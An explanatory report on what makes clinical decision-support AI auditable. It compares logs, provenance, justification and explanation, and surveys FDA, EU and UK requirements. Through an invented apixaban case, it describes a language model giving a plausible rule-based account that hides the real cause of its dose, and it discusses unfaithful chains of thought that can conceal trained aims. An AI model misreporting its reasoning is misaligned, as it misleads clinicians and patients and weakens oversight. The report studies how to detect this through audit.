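# Auditable Reasoning in Clinical Decision-Support AI: What It Requires and Whether Current Systems Can Supply It

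## What is an auditable reasoning chain in clinical decision support?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. It may list likely diagnoses, propose a test or calculate a dose. The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. A reasoning chain is the ordered steps that supposedly lead from the patient's data to the recommendation. An auditable chain is recorded when the recommendation is made, cannot be changed later without detection, and can be checked by someone who does not trust the system.

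Medicine already audits human reasoning at morbidity and mortality conferences, where hospital clinicians review missed diagnoses and ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a test. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical candidate for such a review, in which a patient has pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal and the team looks for an abdominal complication, but the cause is a blood clot in the lung. Reviewers need to know which diagnoses the team considered and which results changed its assessment.

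Software that contributed to the decision should leave a record sufficient to answer the same questions. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026), which proposes writing clinical decision logic in a form that others can inspect, requires that an organisation be able to show how it reached a decision and why that process deserves trust. According to the paper, current practice typically offers a narrative description tied to opaque code.

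### Four kinds of system

How much a system can leave behind depends first on how it produces an output.

In the simplest case, people write explicit rules and the program tests the patient's data against them. For example, a rule might show a warning when someone prescribes drug B to a patient who takes drug A. Early medical expert systems could print a trace of their inference steps, and *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017) describes those traces as the basis for later work on explanation. People still build systems this way. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) presents an engine that turns a patient's data and encoded disease knowledge into a list of facts, a trace of the rules applied, and conclusions linked to their sources.

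To build a statistical risk score, a developer fits a weight to each input using the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, rather than writing the rule by hand. In the common logistic form, the program multiplies each input x by its weight b, adds the products to a constant b₀ to get z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, and converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. More elaborate scores replace the sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, whose arithmetic nobody can follow by eye.

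An image classifier is a neural network that passes the pixels of a scan through many layers of numerical operations and returns a probability for each finding. It learns its weights from labelled images, and its intermediate layers need not correspond to concepts a radiologist would recognise. *CheXplain* (2020), a project that worked with physicians to design an explanation tool for medical imaging, noted that existing methods could mark the region of an image that mattered to a classifier but could not show how the classifier got from that region to "edema" (a build-up of fluid).

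A language model generates text one fragment at a time, with each fragment chosen according to probabilities that depend on all the text so far, including any parts of the patient's record the model has received. It generates the recommendation and the reasons for it the same way, so a sentence that cites a dosing rule is no evidence that the rule was applied.

Real products mix these. In Decision2Care, Bao and colleagues' emergency-care system, a model returns a probability for every option at each step. A fixed-rule controller then acts on those probabilities, ordering any test whose probability reaches 0.5.

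### A constructed case: the apixaban dose

The case that follows is constructed. The patient and the system are invented; the dosing rule is real.

Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. Doctors prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation should take 5 mg twice daily. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of these: age 80 or over, body weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

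The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1. She takes none of the interacting drugs for which the label makes a separate reduction. A language model reads her whole chart and recommends apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily, citing the dose-reduction rule because she is over 80 and under 60 kg. The explanation is accurate and the dose is correct, but the model's recommendation was driven by the phrase "on low-dose apixaban" in a referral note.

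That line is poor evidence for her current dose. The label also sets 2.5 mg as the standard dose after hip or knee replacement, and for preventing another clot after at least six months of treatment for an earlier one, so the line may have been written for a different problem.

Then a nurse reweighs the patient and corrects the chart to 63 kg.

| | Weight recorded as 58 kg | Weight corrected to 63 kg |
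|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | Yes (82) | Yes (82) |
| Weight 60 kg or less | Yes | No |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | No (1.1) | No (1.1) |
| Dose under the label | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |
| System's recommendation | 2.5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg twice daily |

The patient would now get half the labelled dose of a drug meant to prevent stroke. The first answer was right, so a reader could not have foreseen the problem from it.

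A perturbation test changes part of the input and checks the output, as when the weight was corrected here. The dose stayed at 2.5 mg, so the system did not apply the rule it cited, provided that the second run used 63 kg and not a stored copy of the old weight. The test does not show that the dose came from the referral note. To establish that, someone would have to delete the note, run the system again and find that the dose changed, preferably several times, since a language model's answers can vary between runs.

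Other papers describe the same pattern. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) considers patients with a symptom that is decisive for a diagnosis, and separates two ways a model can fail them. The model may miss the diagnosis, or it may make the right diagnosis without relying solely on the decisive symptom. The paper treats the second failure as a fault in its own right because it needs a different repair. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, gives an invented anticoagulation case in which two models both reach a score of 2 and recommend treatment, but one model's written reasoning contains four systematic errors. An auditor who saw only the scores and recommendations would pass both models.

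### Log, provenance, justification and explanation

People ask for "the reasoning" behind a recommendation and may get any of four different things.

A log records what happened. In the apixaban case it would show when the system opened the chart and returned "2.5 mg twice daily", and which doctor accepted the recommendation. Provenance is where the data came from: the 58 kg from a ward weight chart, the creatinine from the hospital laboratory, the referral note from an outside clinic. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a framework for governing software that coordinates care, such as arranging a move to a nursing facility. The framework has a ledger of compact, linked entries, one for each transaction, and a fuller decision record that ties every claim to a timestamped pointer to its source. It has so far run on retrospective hospital data, not in live care.

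Perfect logs and provenance would not have exposed the fault in the apixaban case. They would show that the system's input included the referral note, the patient's weight and age, and perhaps two hundred other items, but not which of these determined its output.

A justification is a set of reasons why the recommendation is right. Here the reasons are the label's rule and the patient's age and weight. This is a good justification because anyone with the chart and the label can confirm it in a minute. A justification is checkable if a reader can verify its reasons against the patient's record and published sources, regardless of what produced the output. An explanation is an account of what produced the output, which in this case was the referral note.

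The literature does not use "explanation" and "justification" consistently. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found that some researchers treat justification as a synonym for explanation, some as a part of it, and others as a separate category. *CheXplain* separates them because many of the useful ideas from its design work with physicians drew on information from outside the model. Its designers classed these ideas as justification. They recommended more explanation for radiologists, who analyse the images, and more justification for referring physicians, who use the result.

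Separating justification from explanation matters because a justification can be sound while the explanation is alarming, and the two require different evidence. A reader can check a justification by looking up its sources. Bao and colleagues, whose system links its diagnostic reasoning to medical sources, note that the links alone do not establish how individual patient findings affect a decision. They tested this by withholding findings and repeating the diagnosis. Without the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, accuracy among patients admitted with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Withholding the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. These results are evidence of what the system's diagnoses depend on, which a reader could not have learned from its sources.

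### Faithful and plausible accounts

An explanation can read very well and still be wrong about the system. The terms now commonly used for this distinction come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An account is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For a clinical system, a faithful account identifies the factors that produced the recommendation and how they combined. The apixaban system's citation of the dosing rule is highly plausible but unfaithful to what produced the output.

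Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an interpretation that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning. An unconvincing interpretation would at least make the judge cautious.

They also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a reader who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Even senior physicians who rate a system's written reasoning are measuring only its plausibility. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users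 would learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked.

Establishing what caused a model's answer requires a perturbation experiment, which alters the evidence or the reasoning and observes the output. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) acknowledges that its scoring scheme for language models in medicine cannot replace such an experiment, because a high score describes only the written reasoning. Its companion review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), identified only one such clinical experiment, on multiple-choice questions, although research on language models in general has already shown that written reasoning can be unfaithful to the process that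 produced the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees, not judged as a yes-or-no property. Any account of a model that a person can read is an approximation that leaves something out, so for some inputs it will not match the model. A critic can always find such an input, so every method will fail a standard that allows no counterexamples. They propose measuring how faithful a method is either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, down to a single case.

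An auditor mostly needs to know when a system's cited reasons are faithful. Suppose the apixaban system follows the dosing rule when the chart doesn't mention an earlier dose, and follows the note of that dose when it does. Its cited reasons might then be faithful for nine patients in ten, but that average doesn't help the tenth patient. It would be more useful to find that the reasons are unfaithful when the chart mentions an earlier dose.

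Doctors do not always meet this standard either, which is a fair objection to applying it to software, but a weaker one than it seems. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* acknowledges that human experts are sometimes unable, or even unwilling, to explain a decision, but still insists that clinicians must be able to retrace what a machine did. Colleagues can question a doctor, who is responsible for the answer. Software cannot be questioned or held responsible in this way, but anyone with access to the same version and inputs can rerun its decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a doctor.

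### Who audits, and when

The clinician at the bedside audits first and has perhaps a minute to decide, before acting, whether 2.5 mg is right for this patient. A checkable justification is enough to settle that question. A doctor who compares the current weight with the label will catch the error at 63 kg without knowing anything about the referral note, but the doctor may not make that comparison. Faruq and Deoras describe automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, and say it increases when a situation demands urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

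A hospital investigates after something has gone wrong, such as the patient having a stroke on the reduced dose. The investigators need the chart as it stood when the system read it, since it may have changed. They also need the explanation so they can find other patients at risk. They should check the scales and data entry if the cause was a mistyped weight, or search for every patient whose referral letter mentions an earlier dose if the cause was old phrases from those letters.

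Regulators evaluate the software as a product, so they want to know how it behaves across many patients and whether an update has changed that behavior. In the United States, they must first decide which software falls under the rules for medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency makes that decision.

A court may hear the case years later, when the parties have every reason to distrust one another's evidence. By then the vendor may have replaced the model several times, so running the current version would show little about the old one. The record must therefore already contain the inputs and the model version, which are two of the eight requirements for an auditable record. Whether the cited reason is faithful could also matter a good deal. A doctor who accepted 2.5 mg because the screen displayed a valid-looking rule is in a different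 position from one who accepted it with no reason given, and the vendor's position also changes if the displayed rule played no part in the recommendation.

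## What must the record contain for a clinician to check it?

Someone can rerun an old recommendation from the stored inputs and model version. But a doctor can't tell from these whether the recommendation is right, and an investigator can't tell whether anyone has edited the file since. Drug companies, laboratories and clinical trials already keep data for inspectors who don't trust them, and doctors keep notes that a court may read years later. The rules for these records cover most of what an auditable record needs, but they were written for reasoning done by people. Research on language models is more useful for judging whether an account matches what produced a program's output. The eight requirements below are a synthesis of these sources, not a published standard.

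### What inspectors and courts already expect

Inspectors in regulated medicine judge whether data is attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). The acronym appears in FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), which concerns drug manufacturing, and in *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. MHRA treats the additions as emphasis and expects the same of companies under either name. According to GMP Compliance's *Final GCP Guideline on Computerized Systems and Data Integrity*, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) also adds traceability, so that a reader can follow a piece of data, and every change to it, from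 beginning to end.

None of these agencies wrote its guidance for bedside software. FDA's guidance is nonbinding, and MHRA's does not cover medical devices. The principles apply here only by analogy, but the analogy is good because an inspector, like a clinician checking the record, has to reconstruct a past event from whatever was kept.

FDA points out that the number "23" means nothing without a unit such as mg, and that the time of the test, the instrument and the user may also need to be recorded. The 58 in the apixaban patient's chart likewise needs its unit (kilograms), the date of the measurement and the scale used. Without the date, a reviewer cannot tell whether the nurse's 63 replaced the 58 or preceded it.

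MHRA also distinguishes static records, which a reader can only view, from dynamic records, which a reader can work with. An instrument trace becomes static when a laboratory prints it, because nobody can reprocess the printout. Similarly, a reviewer with a PDF of the apixaban recommendation can see the dose and the reasons but cannot change the patient's weight and run the system again.

MHRA warns that laboratory equipment can let someone repeat a test until it gives the result they want, and it expects the record to show any repeated processing. A user could do the same with a language model by asking again until it gave the preferred dose. If the model answered 5 mg four times and then 2.5 mg, a record of only the accepted 2.5 mg answer would hide the first four.

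The analogy fails at "accurate". A log entry can accurately record that the system displayed 2.5 mg and cited the dose-reduction rule at 10:42, even if that citation misrepresents what produced the dose. The MHRA acknowledges a related limit in noting that integrity controls do not guarantee data quality.

Standards for clinical notes overlap with ALCOA. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, requires in *Good medical practice* that formal records be clear, accurate, legible and contemporaneous, meaning made at the time of the event or as soon as possible afterwards. A doctor who finds a gap may fill it later, but the MDU, a UK medical defence organisation, advises in *Can I amend patient records if key information is missing?* that the addition should show when and why she made it, and that she should never overwrite or delete the original text. In US hospitals, the federal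 regulation *42 CFR 482.24* requires the person responsible to authenticate each entry, with a date and time, and requires the record as a whole to support the diagnosis. Medical Protection's *Medical records* (2019) advises doctors that someone else should be able to reconstruct the essentials of a consultation from the record without relying on memory.

### When an account is faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before or with its answer, as a faithful explanation. In the paper's example of an unfaithful chain of thought, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the long side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm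 + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, the model may copy 32 into its last step and give that as the answer without mentioning the line. The chain of thought then still looks like a derivation even though the answer came from the added line.

Causal relevance requires each stated step to affect the answer. A step fails this test if replacing it with its opposite leaves the model's answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the answer to rest on the stated steps and not on something else, such as the planted line. Completeness requires the account to disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, but not every internal operation. Soundness requires the reasoning to be correct by the standards of the field, such as logic or the law.

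The apixaban system's account, at the original weight of 58 kg, meets only one of these conditions.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Fail | The account relies on her weight, but the dose stays the same when the weight changes |
| Causal dependence | Fail | The dose rests on the referral note, not on the rule |
| Completeness | Fail | The account leaves out the referral note |
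| Soundness | Pass | She is over 80 and under 60 kg, and the label's rule does give 2.5 mg |

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. The looser position suits an audit better, because an account that truthfully reports a bad inference is faithful and useful to an investigator. Among the eight requirements, soundness therefore falls under "support for each step", and the other three conditions define faithfulness.

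Tests of faithfulness that delete or edit a reasoning step can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working on the square root of 144. The model still answered 12. One possible reason is that models can have several internal routes to the same answer, and when one is blocked another takes over. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model did not need the step, but the step may still have influenced the answer when it was present. Editing can also produce working that the model would never have written, and the answer may then change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered.

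Planting a hint can show that a model's account is incomplete, if the hint changes the answer and the account leaves it out. It can't show that the account is complete, because an account that mentions the hint may still omit other factors. An auditor of clinical software is somewhat better placed, because she can edit the patient's data without touching the model's text, and an edited value such as a weight of 63 kg is still an ordinary input. But the model may be able to reach the same answer from either the weight or the referral note, so she may need to change them together as well as one at a time.

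### The eight requirements

| Requirement | What it means | Test | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneity | The system saves its account when it makes the recommendation | The account's timestamp, from a clock that its author cannot set, matches the recommendation's and precedes the clinician's decision | Someone can write the account after the patient's stroke, to fit it |
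| Integrity | Nobody can change the record without leaving a trace | An administrator alters one entry; an outside reviewer detects the change and recovers the original | The vendor or hospital can tidy the record before investigators arrive |
| Recorded inputs | The record holds everything the system received, as it then stood, with its origin | A reviewer rebuilds the full input without opening the live chart | The chart now shows 63 kg, and nobody can tell which weight the system used |
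| Recorded versions | The record identifies the exact model, rules, instructions and settings | A reviewer runs that version on the saved inputs and gets the same recommendation, or the same spread of recommendations if answers vary | The vendor updates the system, and tests of the new version reveal little about the old one |
| Support for each step | Each claim matches the patient's record or the cited source, and each conclusion follows | A reviewer checks every step; one unsupported step is a fail | A tidy argument rests on a creatinine of 1.6 that the laboratory never reported |
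| Faithfulness | The account names the factors that produced the recommendation and how they combined | Changing a cited factor changes the output as the account implies; changing an uncited one does not | The account does not predict what the system will do with the next patient |
| Independent verification | Someone who does not trust the vendor can carry out the checks | An outside reviewer reaches a verdict with the record, the sources and access to the software, but without the vendor's help | The vendor's word is the only evidence for the vendor's record |
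| Usability in the time available | The intended reader can find an error in the time the job allows | Clinicians working at normal speed read accounts with planted errors and catch a share fixed in advance | The evidence is all there and nobody reads it |

Software can keep a contemporaneous record more easily than a busy doctor can, but it can still record events too late. MHRA notes that a computer system may not capture the user, date and time until someone presses save, and it expects systems to record critical steps as they happen. A clinical system that saved its account only when the doctor clicked "accept" would lose every rejected recommendation, and those are the ones an auditor would most like to see.

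The record must include inputs that the user never sees, such as the vendor's standing instructions to the model and any documents the system fetched. Inputs must also be dated well enough to show which entries had replaced others, as when a patient has two recorded weights and an old dose in her referral letter. In their review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues found that even the benchmark they consider strongest on reasoning over time does not explicitly test whether a model recognises that a later entry has replaced an earlier one.

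Passing the test for recorded versions is expensive, because the vendor must keep old models in working order for as long as somebody might bring a claim. A version number is no use if the vendor has deleted the model it refers to. MHRA similarly says that companies should keep laboratory data in a form people can work with where later verification depends on that.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, so a pass-or-fail test needs a stated threshold and group of patients. For the apixaban system, a regulator might require the dose to follow the label in at least 99 of 100 altered charts, and apply the same threshold separately to charts that mention an earlier dose.

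Independent verification resembles Criterion 4, one of the conditions FDA uses to decide which software counts as a medical device. It is broader here because the reviewer must be able to check the record as well as the medical reasons.

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, by Alu and Oluwadare, gives a shorter list of requirements: an identifiable source for every recommendation, a record of every stage of processing, and user-friendly output. The framework is a design with no prototype. It would also restrict the model to reasoning from sources retrieved from a vetted collection, which should reduce invented references. But the system also needs the patient's chart, which would include the referral note. The apixaban system could meet all three requirements by citing the label, logging each stage and displaying a clear answer, while still following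 the note.

### How the requirements come apart

A system can do very well on some of the eight and fail others completely. Suppose the apixaban vendor signs and seals its log within a second of each recommendation. Investigators can then be sure that nobody has altered the account since, but it still cites a rule that the system did not apply.

A record can also be faithful but too long for a clinician to check. Software that calculates a risk score from 500 decision trees can print every branch it followed for a patient. That printout is completely faithful, but no doctor could get through it in a minute. A short summary would be readable, but the vendor would have to show that it is faithful too.

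Support and faithfulness can each occur without the other. At 58 kg, the apixaban account is well supported but unfaithful. If the system had instead displayed "2.5 mg, because the referral note mentions low-dose apixaban", the account would be faithful but poorly reasoned. It would also be much more useful, because the doctor would see at once that the system had copied an old dose and would look up the right one.

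The tests depend on one another more than the requirements do. An account can be faithful even if the hospital kept neither the inputs nor the model version, but nobody can then demonstrate that for the patient concerned. Gaps in basic record-keeping therefore matter more than they seem to, because they also prevent anyone from answering the harder questions.

### Does the account have to be faithful?

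Faithfulness is the hardest of the eight to establish, and a clinician may not need it. On one view, she needs only good reasons for the dose, which she can check herself, and it doesn't matter how the software arrived at it.

Medicine mostly works this way already. US hospital records must support the diagnosis. The GMC's list of what a note should contain, which the MDU's *Dictated notes and best practice* reproduces, includes clinical findings, decisions, drugs proposed, and who made the record and when. It does not include which finding first made the doctor think of the diagnosis. Medical educators grade notes in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues describe R-IDEA, which scores hospital admission notes on their summary of the case, list of possible diagnoses, explanation and alternatives. It measures how well doctors write down their reasoning, not whether the reasons they wrote down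 led them to the conclusion.

Doctors might be unable to report how they actually reached a decision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their own decisions. Barez and colleagues recount this finding and add the example of a shopper who lists sensible reasons for choosing a product when subtle cues in the surroundings influenced the choice. If medicine copes with explanations from colleagues that are partly reconstructed, it seems odd to demand more of software.

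Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding a model's written reasoning to a stricter standard than a person's explanation. First, in critical fields, other evidence such as official documents can test a person's claims, but people often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Of 35 medical papers in their sample that used chain of thought, 14 had central claims that depended on it being faithful. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue an aim that its written reasoning conceals, and people are not normally trained that way. Third, an auditor may inspect a model's internal activity to check its reasoning, but may not inspect a doctor's brain to check hers.

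These reasons are not equally strong. The point about outside evidence favours justification, because a doctor who checks the chart and the label is doing the cross-examination the authors want. They accept this, and ask for either faithful reasoning or additional verification. The point about inspection shows that we may examine a model's internals more than that we can, because by the authors' own account current tools for doing so scale poorly to the largest models. The point about training is harder to answer. Medicine copes with doctors' reconstructed explanations partly because it has long experience of how doctors go wrong, but it has no such experience with a program that developers have rewarded for sounding right.

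Supporters of justification also point to drugs that doctors use without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled explanation. The philosopher Alex John London used such cases in 2019 to argue that reliable evidence that something works can matter more than an account of how, when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it often is in medicine. This is a good argument for using a well-tested system that gives no reasons, but a weaker one for displaying unfaithful reasons. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that its mechanism is uncertain, whereas the apixaban screen shows her the wrong mechanism.

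The main argument for faithfulness is that readers use an explanation to predict what the system will do for the next patient. Someone who reads the apixaban account for a patient of 58 kg will expect the system to recommend 5 mg for a patient of 63 kg, and will be wrong. Barez and colleagues make the same point about a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then explains it from the textbook. The explanation helps the doctor verify the diagnosis, but it could hide systematic errors and encourage too much trust. This matters if readers stop checking after, say, thirty good explanations, because they are then relying on a prediction that an unfaithful account cannot support. Readers who check every recommendation from scratch don't need to predict the system's behaviour.

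#### Where a published rule settles the answer

Even if the system still cites the dose-reduction rule at the corrected weight of 63 kg, the doctor can catch the apixaban error by checking the label.

She can do this because the label is public, lists the facts that matter and gives one dose for each combination of them. She works out the dose herself and compares it with the one on the screen. The system's reasons save her some time by pointing to the right rule, but she would reach the same dose without them. Where a rule like this exists, a checkable justification is enough for the doctor at the bedside, but the hospital still needs a faithful account to find the other patients at risk.

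#### Where no rule does

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man who had a knee replacement three weeks ago arrives in the emergency department with breathlessness, a cough and a mild fever. An X-ray shows a patch at the base of his right lung. The triage nurse has typed "?pneumonia". The system's differential diagnosis lists pneumonia first, followed by bronchitis and heart failure, and gives the fever, cough and patch as its reasons for pneumonia.

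The justification passes because all three findings are in the chart and textbooks link them to pneumonia. But a blood clot in the lung can also cause all three, and recent knee surgery makes a clot more likely. Published scores can help a doctor estimate the chance of a clot once she has thought of one. However, no rule ranks all of this man's possible diagnoses, so she cannot recalculate the list as she could the apixaban dose.

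Suppose the system ranked pneumonia first because the nurse had suggested it. The doctor would believe she had two independent opinions, when the system had only repeated the nurse's. Checking the three findings would not reveal this, but deleting the nurse's comment and rerunning the system might. Deleting the knee operation and rerunning the system might likewise show whether it had affected the ranking. Bao and colleagues' experiments with withheld test results used the same principle.

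The missing clot would be easier to notice if the system had to state the case against each serious alternative, as the R-IDEA headings encourage doctors to do. But systems seem to be weak at this part of the work. A review by Jiang and colleagues describes a study in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 leading models on 29 standardised cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at early reasoning and at generating the list of possibilities, and they tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon. In another study in the review, by Ismail and colleagues, models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria on five difficult scenarios, but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the criteria that the clinicians who wrote the test had marked as critical for safety. A reader who confirms every sentence on the screen may therefore still miss a dangerous omission.

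Even a full list would not settle how much each item should count. No textbook rule sets how much an operation three weeks earlier should count against a fever and a patch on an X-ray, and two good doctors might differ. A faithful account would at least show the doctor that the system gave the operation no weight, though she would have to recognize for herself that this was a mistake.

So a doctor reading an open differential needs some evidence of faithfulness, but she can hardly run experiments while treating a breathless patient. Someone else has to run them beforehand on many altered charts and give her a usable result, such as how often the system's first choice changes when the triage comment does. Barez and colleagues recommend something similar. They say that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation should also report tests of its faithfulness. Until a vendor has those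 results, it could reasonably head its three reasons "Findings that support pneumonia". The heading "Why the system chose pneumonia" would make a claim about the software for which the vendor does not yet have evidence.

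## What do regulators in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom require?

In the United States, a vendor can keep its software outside medical-device regulation partly by giving clinicians reasons they can check. The vendor does not have to show that those reasons produced the recommendation. European and British rules require more logging and risk assessment, but they also do not require a faithful account of how the software reached each recommendation that a doctor reviews.

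### Which software escapes device regulation in the United States

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA interprets these criteria in guidance dated 29 January 2026.

Under Criterion 1, software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing is a device, so FDA still oversees every image classifier that reads scans. A single blood glucose result is an acceptable input, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not. Criterion 2 requires the software to work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Under Criterion 3, the software must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and software that advises patients directly is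 a device. Criterion 4 requires the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

The invented apixaban system easily meets the first two criteria, because age, weight, creatinine and a referral note are ordinary medical information. But FDA reads criterion 3 as excluding software that gives one specific treatment output, and this system gives one dose. Where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The label allows one dose for each combination of age, weight and creatinine, so the vendor would have a decent argument that the policy covers this system. This protection is weaker than a statutory exemption, since the guidance is nonbinding and FDA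 can revise it.

FDA's examples show that the discretion is narrow. It covers software that recommends a single care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not the same software for acute back pain after an injury. A differential diagnosis may list a single condition if the alternatives are highly improbable. A system that returned only "pneumonia" for the man who became breathless three weeks after his knee replacement would not qualify for the discretion, because a blood clot is not highly improbable in his case.

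### What Criterion 4 asks for

The FDA recommends that vendors supply four kinds of information. A vendor may use another approach if it still lets the clinician review the basis for the software's recommendations.

The first is the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients. For the apixaban system, this might be dose selection by prescribers for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. A doctor would know not to use the system for someone taking the drug after hip surgery. FDA also uses this item to rule out critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events can therefore go unregulated, while software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

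The vendor should also identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. This is easy for a calculator with three inputs but much harder for a language model that reads the whole chart. If the apixaban vendor lists only age, weight and creatinine, it leaves out the referral note that determined the dose, but "the patient's chart" would be too vague to be useful, though accurate. FDA adds that recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. The three-item list would arguably breach this, though a doctor could not tell that from the screen.

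The third item is a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It should summarise the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning. It should describe the data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether their patients resemble the people in it, and report the results of clinical studies, including groups in which performance was untested or varied widely. All of this describes the product, so the text is the same for the 82-year-old woman as for any other patient.

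Only the fourth item concerns the individual patient. The output should present relevant facts about her, along with what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In the apixaban case, a good display would warn that the chart contains two weights, 58 kg and 63 kg, on either side of the label's cutoff. That warning would probably help the patient more than any explanation of how the model works, because it would direct the doctor to her weight, which decides the dose.

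The FDA wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, with more detail available on request. It acknowledges that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, and it allows no exception for complex or proprietary software.

#### The kidney-disease example

FDA's main example is software for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It applies practice guidelines to the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record, and lists treatment options. The vendor states the intended use, which is not time-critical, and expects users to have the time and training to understand the guidelines. The vendor also identifies the inputs and the quality they need, names the guidelines, and describes how it developed and validated the software. The output shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for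 each option, and whether any expected input was missing.

For this software, justification and explanation are nearly the same. The program applies the guideline's criteria, so an accurate display of which criteria the patient meets also describes how the program reached its list. FDA suggests more generally that clinicians benefit from understanding how the logic "was applied for the patient".

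For rule-based software, this comes close to a request for faithfulness. But a language model could produce the same display without having applied the criteria, as the apixaban system did at 58 kg. None of the four items calls for a perturbation test, which would show whether the model had applied the criteria. Under Criterion 4, FDA also does not ask the vendor to store the inputs, the model version or the displayed reasons, so a vendor could meet every item without keeping a record of what the doctor saw.

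#### What regulated devices must show instead

Software must meet Criterion 4 to stay outside device regulation. Software that fails it can still be sold legally if the manufacturer meets FDA's requirements for devices. Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k) review, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can go through De Novo classification. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers must also run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

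These duties mostly concern the product's performance and control. The FDA can set special controls for a type of device, including what its labelling must disclose, but there is no general duty to explain each output or keep a record of the reasoning behind it.

FDA therefore allows an image classifier to remain opaque if its manufacturer provides adequate evidence that it works, much as doctors prescribe lithium although its mechanism is not settled. Exempt software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but FDA does not review evidence of its accuracy before sale. This arrangement makes sense if clinicians actually carry out that review, but it protects patients much less if they accept the first plausible reason on the screen. FDA recognises this possibility in its discussion of automation bias.

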